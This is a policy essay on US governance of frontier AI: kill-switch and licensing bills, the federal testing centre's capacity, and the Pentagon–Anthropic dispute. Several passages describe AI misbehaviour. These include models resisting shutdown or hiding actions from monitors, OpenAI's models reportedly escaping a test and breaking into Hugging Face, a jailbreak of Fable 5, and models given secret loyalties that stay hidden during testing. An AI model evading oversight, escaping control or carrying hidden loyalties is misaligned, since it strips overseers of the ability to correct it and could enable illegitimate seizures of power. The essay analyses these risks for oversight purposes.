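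If courts followed the 2001 decision, a law limited to dangerous abilities such as hacking would have a reasonable chance of surviving, but a law that let officials judge a model's opinions would not. The James Madison Institute fears that the first kind of law could turn into the second, because an administration that can hold up a company's revenue can ask for concessions about what its models say. This worry is realistic, since Trump has already issued an executive order against "woke AI". A statute could reduce the danger by listing the only grounds on which officials may refuse a model.

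### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two House bills introduced on July 23, 2026 would let the government stop models without creating a general licensing requirement. The more detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as a developer's revenue and spending on AI grow. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes duties to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, for the largest developers, undergo assessment by outside organisations that the Commerce Department would license.

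Section 8 of the bill lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the bill, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight or expert help with a biological weapon. The secretary could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

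The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days and need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could then ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show the evidence and justify the order. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it, but only after making new findings based on current facts. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

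These protections are much stronger than those Anthropic had in June, but courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the section, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A similar order under the FRONTIER Act could begin and end without a judge deciding whether the evidence supported it, though the developer would get to see that evidence if it asked for a hearing.

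The bill also makes section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid this limit by giving another reason for a restriction. Commerce could argue, for instance, that the military-intelligence risk in its June letter is a separate ground. It is also unclear how much the clause would help a company that receives an informal request. The bill makes improper restrictions unenforceable, but officials don't need to enforce a request that the company obeys.

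*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would run the system. It adds that officials could raise the computing threshold but never lower it. As training methods improve, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and officials would need a new law to cover them.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is mainly about models that act against their operators' wishes. It applies to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to be able to cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down completely. After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so, with fines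 of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

Covered incidents include cases in which a system resists being shut down, hides its actions from its monitors or pursues a goal nobody intended. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have counted, because a person was directing the model. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify, because the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, while the government could reply that the test ended when the models got out.

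A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, so it would get to court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But the order would have no expiry date, and it would stay in force while the request for reconsideration was pending.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) presents the bill as a possible knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the bill's text is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The article's better objection comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer expects companies to do only what the law requires, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. He also doubts that officials could use the switch quickly enough to end an attack. An agent that breaks into another company's network may finish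 within hours, while the secretary would first have to learn of it, consult two other officials and decide that it was a covered incident. Requiring companies to build the switch could still help, because they could use it without waiting for an order.

Neither bill had left committee by late summer, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Rep. Ted Lieu wanted his bill passed in 2026, according to his office's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But the House had only one working week in September before it broke for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

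Any bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. Democrats would therefore need either enough Republican votes to override a veto or the signature of President Trump, who in September called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

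## The federal testing centre and the capacity that oversight needs

Both House bills would let a cabinet secretary stop a model, but the secretary can use that power well only if someone in government can tell which models are dangerous. At the Commerce Department, that is the job of the AI testing centre, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

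A body that oversees frontier AI needs skilled staff, computing power, access to models and company records, secure facilities, independence, the power to act on its findings, and speed. CAISI has good access to models and can work fairly quickly, but it is weak in most other respects.

### Three names and three directors

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it CAISI and directed it more towards national security and foreign models. In the department's announcement, he complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page sets out the centre's current mandate, which covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help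 with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months and that the department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, NIST, has been acting director since.

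### What $10 million buys

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, gets about eight times as much, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The think tank IFP puts the centre's 2026 funding at $15 million, counting part of a loan from a federal technology fund.

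IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. The British institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, according to AI Directory's *uk ai security institute model for government ai testing*.

The centre also has to compete with AI companies for those people. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a post there for an AI research scientist, with a salary between $120,579 and $195,200. The top of that range is close to the limit for most federal employees. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says that AI companies often pay new PhD graduates twice that limit (about $390,000) and senior researchers at least five times as much as the limit (nearly $1 million). Some researchers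 also own shares in their employer, which makes it harder for them to join the government.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Low pay would be easier to accept in a temporary job. But a tester who expects to return to an AI company in two years may be reluctant to offend one.

Computing is a smaller expense, because testing a model costs far less than training one. IFP's budget for a fully equipped centre implies about $6 million a year for computing, out of $84 million. Testers need computing power because a model's performance depends on the software around it, and they have to try many arrangements of that software to find the model's best performance. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check, for instance, whether it failed because the question was faulty.

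According to IFP, $84 million would let the centre do all the work that the administration gave it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, while $26 million would pay for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared that request before Anthropic announced Mythos. Representative Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law with $20 million a year. He thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, and he proposed that amount in committee but then withdrew the proposal.

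IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on testing as a share of its government budget. The one-eighth figure is a better guide to how far behind the American centre is, because testing a model does not cost more in a country with a larger budget.

### Access by agreement

Access to models is the centre's main strength. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also provide versions with weaker safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the usual ones.

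But all of this is voluntary. No law entitles the centre to a developer's training records or internal test results, or to models the developer uses only in-house. Records matter more now that many models work as agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can reach the right result and still make a serious mistake along the way, which testers will miss unless they can see every step.

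Other agencies have had trouble getting access too. CISA, which is supposed to protect power and water systems, still did not have Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of limits the White House imposed (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

CISA is also helping to build the NSA's classified benchmark, but its workforce fell from 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that those who left included members of the red teams that simulate attacks.

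Testers need secure facilities because they handle models with weakened safeguards, which would be more dangerous than the public versions if stolen. Some tests also draw on secret knowledge about weapons. The centre's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, but its mandate is to lead only unclassified evaluations, so it depends on other agencies to lead classified ones.

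### Testing and enforcement in different offices

The centre can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but it cannot order the developer to act. A larger budget would not give it that power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities.

The export-control bureau, BIS, can take a model offline, as it did in June, but according to Under Secretary Kessler it leaves evaluating risks to the testing centre. BIS is much larger than the centre, with a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024. But its staff mostly handle licences and investigations for physical goods, and there are too few of them even for that. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region through which many of the smuggled chips pass.

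One reason to keep testing and enforcement apart is that developers may be more open with testers who cannot punish them. But the enforcers then have to use the testers' findings, and it is not clear that BIS did so in June, since the centre was reportedly confident in Fable 5's safeguards.

### Who the centre answers to

In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new executive order. Hindustan Times reports that the White House had also made the centre take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

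The centre still published some work. In July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that a Chinese open-weight model had general abilities similar to those of an American model released six months earlier. UK AISI, the British institute, published an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, carried out jointly with the centre. Neither report was about an American model. In November the Associated Press described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

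The White House has also taken a more direct role in running the centre. In October it planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official gave poor coordination with Commerce as the reason. In November two former officials told Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

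Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Neither side has much evidence yet, and outsiders would struggle to spot a suppressed finding now that the centre publishes so little. The British institute, by contrast, published a report on its own agents' misbehaviour during its July exercise.

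The centre's mandate creates another conflict. The centre is the industry's main point of contact in the government and has to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules, so it may hesitate to announce that an American model is dangerous.

### What the NSA can do, and what secrecy costs

The NSA has much of what the centre lacks. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, including some of the world's best codebreakers. It also has classified networks and knows what hostile states are attempting. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the top models in tests.

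In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, though he does not name them or say why. If he is right, the "de facto licensing" that critics described in the summer has gone further than the delay to GPT-5.6.

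Secrecy can be useful. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and the testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because China might steal it. This stayed secret for months, and in December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption and told them how. An earlier announcement would have alerted hostile states before anyone had instructions for protecting themselves. But VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused, so the NSA may have had limited control over the research.

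Secrecy also has drawbacks. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish again where possible (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers.

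Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging whether others should have a model's hacking abilities, because it wants to use those abilities itself. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that the NSA's AI specialists are helping to put commercial models on classified networks, partly for offensive operations.

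The NSA is also the wrong body to judge many other risks. Its benchmark covers hacking, and its expertise would not help much to decide whether a model discriminates against job applicants or gives children dangerous advice.

### Five doublings in 18 months

Even a well-staffed agency could be too slow to keep up with AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length, measured mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

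If the trend continues, the length of tasks that models can do will double every 3.6 months. A federal rule that takes 18 months to write would span five doublings, a 32-fold increase. Officials who started when models could do 27-hour tasks would finish when models could do 864-hour tasks, or about five months of full-time work for a person. Even a one-year budget cycle would span a tenfold increase.

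A 30-day review is much less of a problem, because the change over that time is only about 1.2-fold. The model under review also stays the same while officials test it. The centre has shown it can work at roughly this speed. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the centre finished assessing it in 22 days and published the results nine days later. But GLM-5.2 was an open-weight model that anyone could download, so the testing could not delay its release.

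METR's measure gives little information about how much risk a model poses. A model that can do tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on what the tasks are, who can use the model, how good its safeguards are and how well potential targets can defend themselves. A model's ability to write software for a week does not show whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Risk can also rise suddenly while the measure stays the same, for example when someone finds a jailbreak or publishes a model's weights.

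A 50% success rate is too low for a hospital that needs software to work every time, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. With five independent attempts, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is lower if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

The trend does show that a rule tied to a particular test will soon be out of date. This also weakens IFP's budget, which assumes that many tests can run for years without major changes. If models improve as fast as METR estimates, the centre will have to keep building harder tests, and checking how long a person needs for a five-month task is slow and expensive. Congress could reduce the problem by writing lasting duties and procedures into law and letting an agency update the tests and thresholds.

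### How the nuclear regulator built its capacity

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is an example of an established technical regulator. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, much as CAISI is supposed to help AI companies and test their models. Congress split those jobs in 1974 because it doubted that one agency could do both properly.

In 2024 the nuclear commission had a budget of more than $900 million and about 2,800 staff. Most of the money comes from the companies it regulates, which pay annual fees and more than $300 for each hour staff spend on their applications. The companies must pay, and Congress still sets the budget. A similar system could fund AI testing. Five developers had agreements with the centre in May. If they split IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million a year.

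The commission keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They can enter the plant and read its records without asking permission, and the commission can order a plant to shut down. AI testers have no comparable rights.

But the commission still relies heavily on the industry. Plant operators do most of the testing and analysis, and inspectors check a sample of it. In 2001 the commission's staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. They then let it run until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the delay was in large part meant to spare the company money. The commission had ample staff, legal power and inspectors on site,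 but it did not use them in time.

The commission's independence is not guaranteed either. President Trump dismissed one of its members in June 2025. A month earlier, he had ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That is fast for nuclear power, but by METR's estimate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double five times in that period.

### Whether the government can catch up

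A common objection to government oversight of AI is that public agencies will always lag behind the companies. Agencies pay less, hire more slowly, and first see a model only after its developer has studied it for months. On this view, a bigger budget would only produce a larger agency that was still behind.

But testers only need to be able to find a frontier model's dangerous abilities and judge its safeguards, which takes fewer people and much less computing than building the model. Governments also know things that companies don't, particularly about weapons and foreign spies. $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, as IFP points out, so the US could easily afford a centre as large as Britain's.

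The government can also draw on outside staff and money. IFP suggests temporary staff from universities and other agencies, and a foundation that could accept private money for work such as fellowships. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, which private organisations run mainly for a government agency. One example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds NASA's Mars rovers. These centres can pay staff more than the civil service can.

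The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint existing centres of this kind, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the NSA's standards for testing AI. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. Publishing the criteria would be cheap and would answer one of the main complaints about the June executive order. A weakness of the first proposal is that the Defense Department would be paying the centres to check the work of the NSA, one of its own agencies.

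The federation has separately proposed that the Commerce Department set up a new research centre, the National AI Laboratory. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. But recent centres have taken about 18 months to establish, so the government would do better to start with existing ones.

Borrowing from companies can be slow too. In February 2025 the testing centre agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. Their first test, a set of 600 chemistry questions, came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It usefully showed that models usually answered questions even when they recognised that the answer could be used for harm. But Scale's customers include companies whose models the government needs to judge, and Meta, which builds frontier models,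 bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

The government can therefore buy or borrow most of the staff, computing and facilities it lacks, though some will arrive late. But Congress would have to pass a statute to provide a legal right to company records and protection for a director whose findings are unwelcome. H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously, would at least give the centre a basis in law.

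## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The federal government is also a customer of AI companies, and in 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic over the terms of sale. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the government tried to exclude it from federal work.

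### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). National-security users got a version called Claude Gov, with looser terms than those for the public. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's decision.

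Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a copy of Claude Gov, Anthropic cannot alter it, see what users ask it or shut it down the way it shut down two other models in June. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it. The Pentagon therefore controlled how its people used the copies it had, but Anthropic could still decide how to train the next version and what to agree to in a contract.

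In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy in January 2026, when he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. In emails to the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, Dario Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

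Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government business, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that the military makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it this kind of access.

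In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on March 3. Michael, who had just written the memo justifying them, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft on March 4 and said, "I think we are very close here."

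OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. But it said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and that it would keep its own safeguards running. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI's published wording barred its models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI's limit would therefore loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, while Anthropic's would not have changed. OpenAI later negotiated further wording on the surveillance of Americans.

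### What the Defense Production Act lets a president compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. The president can use it to make a company accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence, and fill that contract before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilfully disobeying is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Pentagon uses these powers routinely, mostly to get parts for weapons ahead of commercial customers.

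It is much less clear that the act lets a president rewrite a supplier's terms. Federal regulations for priority orders let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply what was ordered. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, because they had applied to the Pentagon from the start, and that a Claude retrained to have no reservations was a product it had never sold. The government could have answered that a limit on use is not a term of sale, and that the executive branch can change its own regulations. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court has had to decide the question.

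Invoking the act would have gained him little at first. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, so for most purposes it lacked only permission. The act would have mattered more for future models, which only Anthropic could train.

### What a supply-chain designation does to a supplier

Hegseth also threatened to shut the company out, and he used two laws to do it. Congress wrote the older one, section 3252 of title 10, in 2010 because it feared that hostile states could plant malicious code in military equipment. It lets the secretary bar a company from supplying the Pentagon's national-security systems, directly or through another contractor. The newer law, section 4713 of title 41, dates from 2018, and other executive agencies can use it too. According to CGTN (2026), Anthropic was the first American company the government had publicly designated.

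Hegseth's social media post went further than either designation. Under section 3252, a shipbuilder would have to keep Claude out of a navy command system, but could still use it to write advertisements. The post would have made the shipbuilder give up either its navy work or all business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. By then, more than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them, and the company estimated it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

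### Two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while the rest of the case went to a trial court in California.

The California judge, Rita Lin, provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the 2010 law. That definition covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on its contract terms.

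The government had little evidence. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle. He repeated this claim in a court declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next one a week later, and the government later argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. Lin also noticed that Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have made the government rely on a supplier he called a danger to the country.

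The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

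The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude not to do certain things. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but considered them irrelevant. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its terms, not because of what Anthropic said. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"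 as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts also took different views of the facts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that evidence of two episodes persuaded the majority. In one, Claude would not answer questions from an agency's researchers. In the other, Anthropic described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. Lin had considered what seem to be the same episodes. In the first, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the public version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive talking with a software vendor had questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that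 the company did not object to that use.

The majority asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. That test is easy to meet, so the ruling is better evidence of how much freedom the Pentagon has than of how dangerous Anthropic is.

Every major developer also trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading of "manipulate", an official who thought the refusals might get in the way could designate any of them. Anthropic made a broader version of this argument on October 13, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It said the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied in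 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

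Both rulings stand for now. Contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work but can use it for other customers. The ruling does not stop civilian agencies from buying it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create trouble for everyone who relies on Anthropic's models in federal work.

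### Who should limit what the military does with AI

The Pentagon's best argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. For example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. An officer who has minutes to respond to an attack cannot wait for a company's answer.

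This is a good reason not to depend on Anthropic, but it does not justify damaging the company's other business. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Lin agreed that he was free to choose among them. Anthropic's lawyer similarly told the D.C. Circuit that the government can decline to buy Claude if it does not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon responds that Claude could still reach it inside other companies' products. Lin thought the ordinary rules for barring subcontractors could deal with that, and nothing in the record explained why they would not.

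Anthropic's case rests on a supplier's right to decline work, but it has different grounds for its two limits. Its reason for the limit on weapons is mainly technical. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, and a manufacturer does not make military policy by refusing to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. This objection would weaken if the models became more reliable. The limit on surveillance is a judgment about what the law ought to forbid, which a company is in a much weaker position to make.

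The law leaves gaps on both autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress's approval. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told a senator that it did not think this ruling applied to location data it bought from brokers. An agency that bought records on millions of people used to need many analysts to read them. An AI model could combine the records into a profile of each person, and the agency might not need any new legal power to use it this way.

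It is also hard for anyone outside the government to test whether a secret use is lawful. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the people suing could not show that the government had probably monitored them. In practice, "all lawful uses" may mean whatever the executive branch's lawyers consider lawful.

Even so, a private contract is a poor way to fill a gap in the law. Anthropic's limits covered only one supplier, and Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon observed them. A competitor signed with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Congress could write limits that apply to every supplier and that the next administration could not negotiate away.

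### Ruling with fewer people

A larger fear among some opponents of government control is that advanced AI could free a government from the checks on its power. Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a January 2026 essay. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained how this might happen.

Anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, has always needed other people's help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings and officials have to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners planned an assault on the Russian parliament building in Moscow, but elite units refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed after three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, it would no longer matter whether those people refused.

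Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways to get such help from AI. A head of state could insist that military AI systems obey him personally, perhaps arguing that an army needs a clear chain of command. Someone who controls a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden during testing and could spread if that model helped build its successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack their opponents or design weapons, while everyone who might resist had only weaker ones.

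Nothing in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic resembles a coup. Hegseth asked for lawful uses of Claude, and a coup is unlawful. But the dispute shows how little outsiders would see if officials used AI to attempt one. The Pentagon runs its copies of Claude on closed systems, and even Anthropic cannot tell what people ask the model to do there.

The report's safeguards are meant to keep some possibility of refusal and to spread power. Developers and governments would adopt rules against using AI for a coup, and would train military systems to obey the law, not just whoever gives them orders. Independent experts would examine models for hidden loyalties. Several bodies, including the legislature, would have access to strong AI, and the armed forces would buy from more than one supplier so that no one developer's model ran most of their systems.

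A military system trained to refuse illegal orders could misjudge what is legal in the middle of a battle, or an enemy could trick it into refusing a proper order. The US military accepts a similar risk with its soldiers, who have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders. The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a legal obstacle. A developer that, without the Pentagon's agreement, trained a model to refuse illegal orders would be building restrictions into its product, which the majority called manipulation. The Pentagon could then exclude the developer if it reasonably feared that the model would refuse to do something the department considered authorised. Congress could remove this obstacle by requiring military models to refuse illegal orders.

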